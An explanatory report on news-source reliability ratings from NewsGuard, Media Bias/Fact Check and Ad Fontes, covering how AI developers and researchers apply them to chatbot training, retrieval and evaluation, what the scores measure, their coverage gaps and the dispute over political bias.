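# Who should certify source reliability for AI systems, and with what legitimacy

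## Source ratings and how AI systems use them

A source rating is a score or label given to a whole news outlet or website rather than to a single article or claim. Most ratings concern reliability, meaning how far readers can depend on the outlet to publish accurate information and correct its errors, while others concern political lean. Source ratings matter to AI developers because chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the pages they find often contradict one another.

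In February 2023 Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, typed "NATO soldiers fighting in Ukraine" into Bing Chat, Microsoft's new chatbot. According to Semafor's *Can journalists teach AI to tell the truth?* (2023), Bing Chat said the BBC had reported that there were no NATO troops in the country, while a site called "Euro News Weekly" claimed that there were. It added that NewsGuard, a company Crovitz co-founded, rated the BBC as trustworthy and the sources for the opposite view as unreliable. The reader's view of the two claims then depended heavily on a third party's opinion of the publishers. When Semafor's writer ran the same search on Google, the top result was a line from a NATO press release about 40,000 troops under NATO command "in the eastern part of the Alliance", which a hasty reader could easily have taken to mean that NATO troops were fighting in Ukraine.

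### The main raters

NewsGuard, which Crovitz and the journalist Steven Brill started in 2018, employs journalists to score the reliability of websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of journalistic practice. Its data also includes a label for political orientation, but the company says politics plays no part in the score. NewsGuard (2026) reports covering more than 35,000 sources, though its browser extension offers scores with full written reviews for only about 13,000 sites.

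Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives each source a grade for factual reporting, from "very high" to "very low", and a separate label for political bias. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) counts over 9,200 sources in its database. Failed fact checks account for 40% of the factual reporting grade. According to the definitions reproduced in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024), a source with the top grade has never failed a fact check, while one with the bottom grade is almost always unreliable.

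Ad Fontes Media also rates both reliability and political lean, and is best known for its Media Bias Chart, which plots each outlet on those two axes. AllSides rates only lean, describing its ratings as covering "the bias of content only". An AllSides label could help a developer balance left and right in a list of search results, but it would not have helped them choose between the BBC and Euro News Weekly.

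### Where a rating can enter an AI system

Developers can apply source ratings at several stages, from a model's training text to the reply a user sees. Generally, the earlier the stage, the less users can notice.

The earliest is training data filtering, which means removing or down-weighting some documents before a language model's initial training on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. A developer could use website ratings to drop every page from low-rated sites, or to repeat pages from high-rated sites so that the model trains on them more often. Developers already do similar things with their own lists. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes blocklists of harmful web domains and domains likely to hold personal data as an efficient first safeguard, but warns that they can also remove a great deal of other text. *Factuality of Large Language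 Models* (2024) cites Touvron and colleagues, who built Meta's Llama models, for repeating documents from the sources they considered most reliable. Neither example involves ratings from an outside firm. If a developer did use such ratings to filter training data, users could not tell, because a model's answers don't show which pages were left out.

Ratings could also be used in fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts how an already trained model behaves, often with example answers or people's scores of the model's own answers. The ratings would label answers that rest on well-rated outlets as good and answers that rest on hoax sites as bad, and the model would learn to favour the former. *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data* (McCoole, 2023) lists this among the uses of NewsGuard's product, but it is a seller's account. The closest source to a developer's view is an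 unnamed OpenAI safety engineer whom Semafor quoted in 2023. He explained that people had trained the company's models by scoring answers for how convincing and accurate they sounded, whether or not those people knew the subject, and that OpenAI was considering better checking tools for them. He also imagined AI systems that check facts in real time, guided by signals like NewsGuard's, but he did not describe fine-tuning on source ratings. A user of a model trained this way might notice that it favoured certain outlets, but would get no explanation.

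Retrieval is the step in which an AI system searches for documents and reads them before it answers. Most published engineering work on source credibility concerns this step, and *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tests three ways to use credibility ratings in it. The system can discard documents from low-credibility sources before ranking the rest. It can keep all the documents and rank them by both relevance and credibility, with a weight that sets how much credibility counts. Or it can leave the ranking unchanged and give the model a short description of each source next to the passage, to use as it writes.

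The arithmetic of the ranking method is simple. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the formula

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where sim(q, d) measures how closely document d matches query q, and λ(s) is a number for the credibility of the type of source that d comes from. Suppose a hoax page matches a question very well, at 0.9, but its source type has a λ of only 0.5. It scores 0.45 and drops below a duller page that matches at 0.6 from a source type with a λ of 0.9, which scores 0.54. On a collection of 120 health documents this change raised the share of good results in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. The test was a controlled one in which metadata made the poor sources identifiable, and the open web is less obliging. The credibility numbers also belonged to types of source and not to individual outlets,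 so the result supports the mechanism more than it supports any firm's ratings.

Many chatbots list the pages they relied on, but users do not see the pages that the system ranked lower or excluded. NewsGuard does advertise that its own chatbot (2026) draws only on 12,000 publishers the company has vetted. Bing Chat's answer about NATO was unusually open because it gave both the rater's name and the verdict.

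A developer can also check an answer after the model has written it. A list of known false claims suits this check. Software compares the draft with the list and blocks or rewrites whatever matches. The user gets a correction or a refusal, probably without learning what triggered it. Source ratings can have a smaller role at this stage, as scores shown beside the citations. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown these scores to subscribers inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. An answer that cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, appears with that agency's score of 15 out of 100. The extension runs in the user's browser and does not change the answer, so a NewsGuard score on a ChatGPT page does not mean that OpenAI uses NewsGuard's data.

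Evaluation, the last of these uses, does not directly change any answer. Testers put questions to a finished system and score its answers, and the developer may or may not act on the results. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories from foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still in most cases. The two findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because a 28% failure rate means that most answers did not repeat the false claims. NewsGuard also sells private audits of this kind to developers, and McCoole describes their results as confidential.

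### What NewsGuard sells and what Microsoft did with it

NewsGuard first hoped to sell its ratings to social media platforms, but Facebook never bought them, and advertisers became the largest source of income. The company then turned to AI. In February 2023, NewsGuard (2023) announced a package of machine-readable source ratings and a catalogue of false claims called Misinformation Fingerprints, since renamed False Claim Fingerprints. The catalogue had 1,310 entries that May. According to NewsGuard, each entry contains the false story, examples of it from different sources and in different languages, rebuttals that cite authoritative sources, and the search terms and hashtags associated with it.

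The ratings cover publishers, while the catalogue covers individual claims. Reliable newspapers sometimes print false claims, and unreliable sites print plenty of true ones, such as football scores. A developer who bought only the ratings would therefore have no direct way to check the claims in an AI system's answers.

NewsGuard's current sales page, *Detox Your AI*, offers both for training and retrieval. It also offers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and alerts about new propaganda campaigns. The page names no AI developer as a customer.

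Microsoft is the only large developer documented as using NewsGuard's ratings. Before Bing Chat, MediaPost's *Microsoft To Give Edge Browser Users Access To NewsGuard Tools* reported an agreement under which NewsGuard would send real-time data to Bing and open its ratings to every department at Microsoft. In May 2023, NewsGuard stated that Microsoft had a licence for the ratings and the catalogue. Microsoft's own support pages describe NewsGuard reliability labels in its tools for schools and warn that many sites will appear as "Unknown".

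The best evidence about the chatbot comes from a Microsoft spokesman, who told Semafor that NewsGuard is one "important signal" that helps Bing bring up more reliable results. Bing Chat ran on Prometheus, Microsoft's version of an OpenAI model, which based its answers on Bing's search results, and so, he said, the chatbot "inherits the NewsGuard data". He confirmed only that the ratings affected the chatbot through retrieval, by influencing the search results the model read. He did not mention training or fine-tuning a model on the ratings.

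NewsGuard itself went further in its May 2023 announcement, saying that Bing Chat used the catalogue to recognise false stories and avoid spreading them. Two months earlier, though, the company's executives had told Semafor that Microsoft had not explained to them exactly how it was using their work. They may have found out in between, but it seems likelier that the announcement described the data's intended use. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024), written after Bing Chat had become Copilot, is more careful. It says that Copilot "can reference" the ratings and the debunked claims, and that people who have installed NewsGuard's extension in Microsoft's Edge browser "may see" scores beside Copilot's citations. People without the extension would normally have seen the citations without scores.

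This arrangement has apparently ended. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*, which appears from its contents to date from late 2025, quotes a Microsoft spokesman as saying the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The Daily Wire is not neutral, since NewsGuard consistently rates it as unreliable and the article is hostile throughout, but a direct quotation from a company spokesman is still decent evidence. The statement doesn't mention Copilot or say when the contract expired, so it is reasonable to infer that NewsGuard's data no longer reaches Microsoft's chatbot, but this is unconfirmed.

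The public knows very little about other developers. In March 2023, Semafor knew of only one technology company with a licence, Microsoft. NewsGuard has since referred to "AI companies" in the plural, generally without naming them. It has a reason not to name them. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), which opposes an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, to identify its customers, argues that disclosure would scare customers away. The list of AI clients could be long or nearly empty. Ratings published on the web can also reach a chatbot without any contract. The Daily Wire reports, for example, that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, cites NewsGuard when asked whether The Daily Wire can be trusted.

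### Ratings as a yardstick in research

Academic researchers are far more open about using ratings, and they rely on them a good deal, in some studies effectively treating them as the correct answers. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares language models' verdicts on news outlets with those of NewsGuard and MBFC, and counts disagreements with NewsGuard as misclassifications by the model. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) uses MBFC's scores to grade the pages that AI search engines cite.

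The most detailed example is *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, October 2025), which tested four assistants on 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs in various countries. The researchers put each claim to the assistants in six wordings, three from an imagined user who wanted to check the claim and three from one who already believed it. They then looked up every cited website in MBFC's data, which covered about 8,000 domains. They filled some gaps with their own rules, counting government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed. A source counted as credible if its grade was "mostly factual" or better, and as non-credible if its grade was "low" or "very low" or if it was satire.

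| Assistant | Sources cited | Credible | Non-credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8,416 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 12,103 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 3,592 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 4,587 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The two rates do not add up to 100% because a large middle group, which includes social media, counts as neither credible nor non-credible. GPT-5's 71% therefore does not mean that the other 29% of its sources were bad. A low average rate of non-credible sources is only partly reassuring, as the last column shows, because an assistant that cites 20 pages per conversation, as GPT-5 did, has many chances to include a bad one. Non-credible sources were most common on climate change and the war in Ukraine. On the war, Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources across the four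 assistants, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. When a Qwen Chat answer cited at least one non-credible source, about 60% of its factual statements rested on such sources.

Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that MBFC and similar resources "embed judgments about media reliability and political orientation", which may reflect regional or cultural bias. How they treat unrated websites is unclear, because the main text excludes them from the rates, while the scoring formula in the appendix gives them a zero, the same as "mixed".

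The second study, *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), took 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots, drawn from conversation records, and put them to three models with web search switched on. For questions of plain fact, 77.0% of the rated sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved had MBFC's high credibility score, against 67.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For questions that called for analysis, the figures were closer, at 75.8%, 71.7% and 70.1%. Low-credibility sources never exceeded about 4%. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because the earlier study also counted "mostly factual" outlets as credible and added its own categories.

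In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron and colleagues also ran the factual answers through an automated fact-checker. With search on, Gemini had the highest accuracy score, 0.916, but the lowest share of highly credible sources. GPT-5.4 had the highest share and scored 0.896. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that a model can cite a smaller share of highly credible sources than another and still score higher for accuracy. That is a reason for caution about treating the credibility of sources as a stand-in for the truth of answers.

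Coverage is the other weak point. Ceron and colleagues note that MBFC is limited to Western sources and recommend replacing it in any non-English evaluation. Even in English the gaps are wide. GPT-5.4 retrieved 3,023 domains for the factual questions, but the credibility figure is based on 660 rated citations, partly because the researchers excluded shops, blogs and other sites they did not class as informational. *The Rise of AI Search* tried to match every domain in its sample and found an MBFC rating for only 20.8% of ordinary search results and 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews. A claim that most of a chatbot's sources are credible may therefore be based on only about a fifth of them.

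*NewsBench* (2026) avoids the gap by using no outside ratings. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against about 230 expert-labelled examples, sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and separately flags media under state control. A fixed formula converts these labels into a score from 0 to 100. This works for websites that no firm has reviewed, but the judgement is much coarser, because a careful newspaper and a careless one are both "journalistic" and get the same score unless a state controls one of them.

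## What a reliability rating measures

A reliability rating is meant to distinguish careful news outlets from careless ones by describing how often they get their facts right and whether they correct their mistakes. A high rating is a reason to believe an outlet's next story, but it doesn't establish that the story is true.

In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) distinguish fact-checkers, who examine a single statement, from fake news researchers, who examine a whole article, and reliability raters, who examine the publisher. They also object to the older practice of using a site's traffic or link-based rank as a proxy for reliability, because those figures measure popularity, and gossip sites and the satirical newspaper The Onion are very popular.

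Political lean and openness about ownership are also separate from reliability. A partisan magazine can be more accurate than a site with no visible politics, which may invent stories. A state broadcaster can name its owner on every page and still publish propaganda, while reporters under a dictatorship may have good reason to hide who they are. However, the rating firms' published methods show that they do not entirely separate these qualities from reliability.

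### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, divides 100 points among nine criteria.

| Criterion | NewsGuard's heading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | Credibility | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | Credibility | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | Credibility | 12.5 |
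| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | Credibility | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | Credibility | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | Transparency | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | Transparency | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | Transparency | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | Transparency | 5 |

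NewsGuard grades each criterion pass or fail. It concedes that this makes some scores less precise, but says that partial credit is not feasible when people rate thousands of sites. A site gets full points for a criterion that does not apply to it, such as the advertising criterion if it carries no ads. Satire sites, and platforms that mainly host users' posts, get a written description but no score.

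The important threshold in NewsGuard's ratings is 60. NewsGuard used to show a green label for sites scoring 60 or above and a red one for those below. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that the icon would show the score instead, with no change to the scoring itself. NewsGuard's wording still separates sites at 60. A site scoring 60 to 74 is "Credible with Exceptions", while NewsGuard describes one scoring 40 to 59 as "unreliable".

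An outlet that fails only NewsGuard's two heaviest criteria, on false content (22 points) and responsible reporting (18 points), still scores 60 out of 100, which counts as credible with exceptions. But according to NewsGuard, failing the first criterion means that a visitor "risks being significantly misled on important topics".

Now suppose a small news blog publishes nothing false, reports responsibly and writes honest headlines. It mixes opinion with news, has issued no correction in the past year, and discloses nothing about its owner, advertising, editor or writers. It scores 22 + 18 + 10 = 50, so it is rated unreliable and falls ten points below the outlet that misleads its readers.

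The first of these outlets is an edge case, because a site that publishes serious falsehoods will often leave them uncorrected as well, which takes off another 12.5 points and lowers its score to 47.5. The outlet's two failures do tend to occur together, since NewsGuard lists failing the false-content criterion as a reason to fail the other. The second outlet is easier to imagine, partly because the corrections criterion is stricter than it sounds. NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year, so an established site that made no mistakes would fail it. Presumably NewsGuard assumes that every newsroom makes mistakes and that an empty corrections page means nobody is admitting them.

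Adding accuracy and disclosure into one score produces awkward results, because points for one can make up for the lack of the other, and an outlet can earn some of the disclosure points by editing its About page. There are decent reasons to count disclosure. Two analysts who disagree about a story can usually agree on whether a site names its owner. A publisher that signs its work also has more to lose by getting it wrong, so disclosure is indirect evidence of accuracy, though weaker than a record of accurate stories. NewsGuard admits that its scoring is a bad fit for highly professional sites that withhold bylines because their journalists are in danger, which get 95 instead of 100.

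The alternative is to set a separate minimum for each quality. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) grades websites from 1 to 5 on accuracy and from 1 to 3 on transparency, and labels a site unreliable if it does badly on either. Good disclosure then can't make up for false content, but the accurate but anonymous blog is treated even more harshly. A developer who licensed NewsGuard's data could avoid both problems by using only the first criterion, because *News Reliability Ratings* includes the result for each criterion as well as the total.

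### How Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes differ

NewsGuard mostly grades a website's practices. MBFC puts the most weight on a tally of errors that other people have found. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers give an outlet four marks from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) and combine them:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

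MBFC grades a score of 0 as "very high" and scores from 2.0 to 4.4 as "mostly factual". Because the marks are added here too, good ones can offset a bad one. An outlet with ten or more failed fact checks gets the worst mark, 10, in the first category. If its other marks were perfect, its total would be 4.0 and MBFC would call it mostly factual, though a real outlet with that record is unlikely to have perfect sourcing.

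The first mark also counts errors without adjusting for how much a source publishes. Ten uncorrected errors in five years count the same for a newspaper that printed 100,000 stories as for a site that printed 200. MBFC rarely checks facts itself and relies mostly on members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the main professional association of fact-checkers. A source can therefore get a perfect mark because its record is clean or because fact-checkers have ignored it, although MBFC's reviewers add cases they find themselves. They must read at least ten headlines and five full stories per source, and more if the source is difficult.

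MBFC also publishes a "credibility" score, which is easy to mistake for its factual reporting grade. It gives up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for a lack of political bias, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years, and it subtracts points if the outlet's country restricts the press. A source needs six points to be rated highly credible. Two outlets with the same "high" factual grade, worth 3 points, can therefore get different ratings. A large, old and centrist one collects 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 and is highly credible, while a new one with few readers and a clear political lean collects 3 + 1 = 4 and gets "medium". MBFC gives the example of the Bangkok Post, which has a "mixed" factual grade and scores 5, or medium, after losing a point for Thailand's restrictions on the press. Without that deduction, it would have scored 6 and been highly credible. The credibility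 score thus counts political lean and popularity, which the definition of reliability leaves out. Studies that grade chatbots' sources by this score, such as *WILDSEEK*, are therefore partly measuring lean and popularity.

Ad Fontes bases its ratings on individual articles. According to *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Von Wald and colleagues, 2024), three analysts read the same article and score it separately from 0 to 64. One analyst places themselves on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. If their scores fall within eight points of one another, the firm averages them. Otherwise, the analysts discuss the article and may revise their scores. If they still disagree, a second panel takes over.

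The scale measures "News Value and Reliability", so a score depends on the "type of content as well as its accuracy. Factual reporting scores 48 to 64, analysis 32 to 48 and opinion 24 to 32, while articles below 24 are incomplete, misleading or false. A magazine of opinion columns would therefore score lower than an ordinary news site, even if every column were accurate.

Ad Fontes scores an outlet by taking a weighted average of its article scores, with low-scoring articles counting for more. Under a plain average, an outlet that publishes 95 sound reports scoring 50 and five fabrications scoring 8 would get 47.9, barely below the 50 it would get without the fabrications. Otero and colleagues consider a source with even 5% inaccurate or fabricated content "highly unreliable", so they weight such articles heavily, though the exact formula is a trade secret.

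A weighting can only lower a score for problems that appear in the sample, though. Ad Fontes counts an outlet as fully rated once it has rated 15 of the outlet's articles. If 5% of an outlet's articles are fabricated and the 15 are drawn at random, the chance that the sample includes no fabrications is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. Ad Fontes adds articles when the scores vary widely, but the scores will not vary much in a sample that has missed every fabrication. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* acknowledges that the samples are small. The company has so far rated 94,600 articles and shows from 4,770 sources, an average of about 20 per source, including several hundred for each of the best-known sources.

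The firm samples the articles that a site displays most prominently, rather than a random selection. The score suits readers who start at the home page, but a chatbot that retrieves an old page from the archive is applying a score based on a different part of the site.

### How far the raters agree

Given such different methods, the raters agree more than one might expect. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings:

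- NewsGuard's scores for 8,178 websites
- MBFC's ratings of 3,216
- Ad Fontes's freely available ratings of 283
- the trust scores that eight professional fact-checkers gave to 60 sites in an earlier experiment
- a list of 4,767 sites that Lasser's group had compiled from other lists, using the accuracy and transparency grades described above
- the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites.

Lin and colleagues found correlations between pairs of rating sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. At 0.86, one set of scores accounts for about 74% of the variation in the other, and at 0.32 for about 10%. When the researchers compared the order of the sites instead of their scores, the range was 0.32 to 0.90. The weakest correlations probably involve the Iffy index, which lists only bad sites. To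 turn it into a rating, the researchers gave every site on the list a 0 and every other site a 1, so the conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com got the top score because it wasn't listed.

They then combined the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 websites. Most sites had no rating from most of the raters, so the researchers trained software to predict the missing scores from the existing ones. They produced several completed versions of the data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most. Finally, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of many measurements that preserves as much of their variation as possible. That combination captured 68% of the variation and became the new score, which runs from 0.00 for Natural News to 1.00 for Reuters. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's data, as the company's licence requires, but including it barely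 changes the results.

The combined score is useful to researchers, but it adds little to the evidence that raters agree. Ad Fontes had rated only 283 of the 11,520 sites (about 2.5%), so nearly all the scores in its column are estimates. The researchers also selected for agreement when they chose among the completed versions. The correlations between the original ratings are better evidence of agreement.

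Those correlations concern relative quality, so a score of 60 can still mean different things from different raters. In the original data, 80% of the fact-checkers' sites scored below 0.60 on the common scale, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes's. Some of that gap reflects the choice of sites, since two thirds of the 60 sites given to the fact-checkers were hyperpartisan or fake. But a developer who applied NewsGuard's threshold to another firm's ratings would still block a very different set of outlets. Even within NewsGuard's data, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* that splitting sources into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" can compromise a study's validity.

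Agreement of this kind shows that the ratings are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because raters who share a mistake will agree about it. The six sets are also not independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that MBFC had rated as low in credibility. MBFC relies on fact-checkers from the IFCN, and the eight fact-checkers in the experiment came from the same network. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organisations and finds that they use similar criteria, inspired by the principles of good journalism. NewsGuard has also given MBFC a score of 100, which PIEGraph's *Methods and Data*, the documentation of a research tool built on MBFC's ratings, cites as a credential.

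Newer combined datasets can make the overlap harder to see. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* merges lists that range from 13 to 11,519 websites. The largest is probably Lin and colleagues' aggregate, which is almost exactly the same size. If so, some of the agreement in the dataset is between that aggregate and the lists it was built from.

Lin and colleagues admit that a bias common to all the raters would pass into their combined score. They suggest only that the differences in quality "may be veridical", which seems about right. If firms with different methods and customers all put Reuters near the top and Natural News near the bottom, the likeliest explanation is that Reuters is more accurate. That inference doesn't extend to the middle of the scale, where most of the arguments are. The sharpest argument, over why right-leaning outlets tend to score lower, needs separate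 evidence. Lin and colleagues compared ratings only with other ratings. A direct test of accuracy would take a random sample of factual claims from each outlet, have people check them without knowing the outlet's name, and compare the error rates with the ratings.

### From the source to the claim

Even a perfectly accurate rating would describe the outlet, not the particular sentence a chatbot repeats. People easily confuse the two. NewsGuard's *Request for Information on Federal Priorities for Information Integrity Research and Development* (2022), a submission to the US government, offered the company's source ratings as "ground truth" for sorting posts into those that link to dubious sources and those that link to reliable ones. It added that researchers who also used the company's catalogue of false claims could find falsehoods "with even greater accuracy". This suggests that the source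 ratings alone already identify falsehoods, when they only assess outlets.

If 60% of an outlet's claims are true, a developer who blocks it discards 60 true claims for every 40 false ones. A NewsGuard score of 60 is different, because it is a sum of points rather than a percentage of true claims.

Whether blocking the outlet does more harm than good depends on what other sources report. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint stories from better ones, such as the Associated Press. If 50 of the 60 true claims also appear elsewhere, blocking the outlet removes 40 false claims and loses only ten true ones, which most people would accept. But if the outlet is the only one that covers a town's council meetings or reported last night's flood, all 60 are lost, and a chatbot can't answer questions about the flood. The case for blocking is therefore strong for subjects that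 many outlets cover, such as national politics, and weak for local news.

Ranking sources by credibility, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's formula does, is less restrictive than blocking them, because a poor source still comes first if nothing else matches the question. The chatbot can then use it and tell the reader that the information comes from a single weak source.

The opposite mistake is to trust everything from a good outlet. If a newspaper makes 1,000 claims and 98% are true, it has published 20 false ones, twice as many as a hoax site that makes 25 claims and gets 40% wrong. A system that checks only the source would accept all 20 false claims from the newspaper.

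One remedy is to rate each article separately. *Understanding Differences in News Article Interaction Patterns on Facebook* (Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson, 2023) uses Ad Fontes's scores for 19,050 articles because articles from one publisher vary in reliability. Human analysts can't rate every article on the web, so Ad Fontes has trained a model on their work. In late 2024 the model was scoring over 120,000 articles a day, and its scores differed from the human ratings by about four points on average on the 64-point scale. The analysts themselves differ by about three points, so the model imitates them closely, but it is still predicting their judgement.

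A less laborious method gives each article the score of its outlet. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly, 2025) applied Lin and colleagues' scores in this way to 1.4 million articles from 579 websites. The researchers split the articles at the median score of 0.83 and trained models to tell the halves apart from the text alone. The best model was right 87% of the time. The split puts the Washington Post (0.82) and the Guardian (0.75) in the low-quality half. By the researchers' own account, the method does not check whether an article is accurate. It recognises writing that resembles the output of highly rated sites, which a competent forger can also produce.

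Judging an outlet by its articles is no safer than the reverse. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports a system that misjudged 11 of 91 websites. It had only one article to go on for three of the 11, and it rated two of those three highly credible when their actual credibility was low.

### Missing outlets and specialist subjects

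All of this applies only if the outlet has a rating. NewsGuard says that the publishers it covers account for more than 95% of online engagement with news, which is plausible in the countries it knows best. ScienceBlog quotes Lühring saying that manual checks in the United States, Britain and Germany found almost no news sites with substantial traffic missing from the database.

*Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter/X, notes that NewsGuard's coverage is concentrated in North America and Western Europe, and that genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India were among the most shared sites without a rating. The other firms' methods also work less well outside the United States. MBFC says its political scale, which feeds into its credibility score, is still tailored mainly to the United States, and Ad Fontes requires its analysts to live there.

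Coverage is also lower on narrow subjects. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) found that most of the search results it collected, and most of the websites behind them, had no NewsGuard data. The researchers still considered the coverage more than adequate, because unrated sites generally rank lower and fewer people see them. That reasoning suits a study of what people see in search results, but it applies less well to a chatbot, which may read far down the list before it answers.

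A developer must therefore decide how to treat sites that have no rating. If the system treats them as unreliable, it excludes a good but unrated Kenyan newspaper along with the hoax sites. If it treats them as acceptable, it lets in a new hoax site until a rater notices it. Many of the sites that AI search cites are unrated, so either choice can affect more pages than the ratings do.

In science and medicine, a website's reliability rating may reveal little about the quality of a particular study. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) sorted posts by the website they linked to, using a list of 4,417 sites built largely on MBFC's data, and counted every site in the "science" category as reliable. Under that rule, a post counts as reliable whether it links to a sound clinical trial or a badly flawed one on the same journal's website, and even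 if it misreports the trial. NewsGuard's criteria do not help much either. Bylines, labelled advertisements and honest headlines matter in a newspaper, but a medical journal can have all of them and still publish a trial with too few patients.

Reliability can also depend on the subject, which a single score for a whole website cannot show. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a model trained to estimate, from how editors handle a source, whether they treat it as reliable. Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources rates the website Science-Based Medicine as generally reliable, but the model estimated only a 0.20 probability that editors treat it as reliable in biology articles. The most likely reason is that biology editors want the original research rather than commentary on it.

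## Are the ratings politically biased?

Right-leaning news outlets get lower reliability scores on average than left-leaning ones. Critics blame the rating firms' politics, while the firms and several groups of researchers say the outlets deserve their scores. The two sides mostly agree about the numbers but disagree about the cause, and they use the word "bias" to mean different things. The dispute has reached a federal appeals court. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that in October 2026 the court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm from a Federal Trade Commission investigation.

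### Three meanings of bias

In the simplest sense, a rater is biased if one side's outlets score lower on average. By this definition, NewsGuard's ratings are plainly biased against the right, but any accurate rating would also be biased if one side's outlets were less accurate than the other's.

A more serious charge is that raters apply a double standard, treating the same conduct differently depending on an outlet's politics. For example, a rater might overlook an invented source at a liberal newspaper but deduct points for one at a conservative newspaper.

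Rating criteria can hurt one political side even if every analyst applies them fairly. A rule that rewards bylines, corrections pages and named owners favours large, established newsrooms. If one side has more of these newsrooms, its outlets will score higher, whether or not their stories are more accurate.

If the raters apply a double standard or use slanted criteria, a chatbot that relies on the ratings would prefer one side's outlets for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A gap between the two sides' average ratings might result from either problem, but it might also have another cause.

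### The critics' argument

The critics' case has four steps:

1. Right-leaning outlets score much lower on average than left-leaning ones.
2. Right-leaning outlets are about as reliable as left-leaning ones.
3. The gap must therefore come from the raters, through a double standard or slanted criteria.
4. A developer who builds the ratings into a chatbot builds in the bias as well.

The evidence for the first step is good. Critics seldom state the second, although everything after it depends on it.

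The best-known figures come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias. Its first study, *NewsGuard Ratings System Heavily Skews in Favor of Left-Wing Outlets* (Vazquez, 2021), compared the NewsGuard scores of outlets that AllSides had labelled by political lean. Outlets labelled "left" or "lean left" averaged 93 out of 100, and those labelled "right" or "lean right" averaged 66. The repeat a year later, *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), found a gap of 25 points. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* gives the averages as 91 and 66.

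NewsGuard's Matt Skibinski objected that the first study covered only 31 left-leaning and 24 right-leaning sites, or 0.7% of the 7,500 the company had rated, and called them "cherry-picked". The MRC answered that AllSides had compiled the list and assigned the labels. ConWebWatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard*, which is very hostile to the MRC, recounts the exchange.

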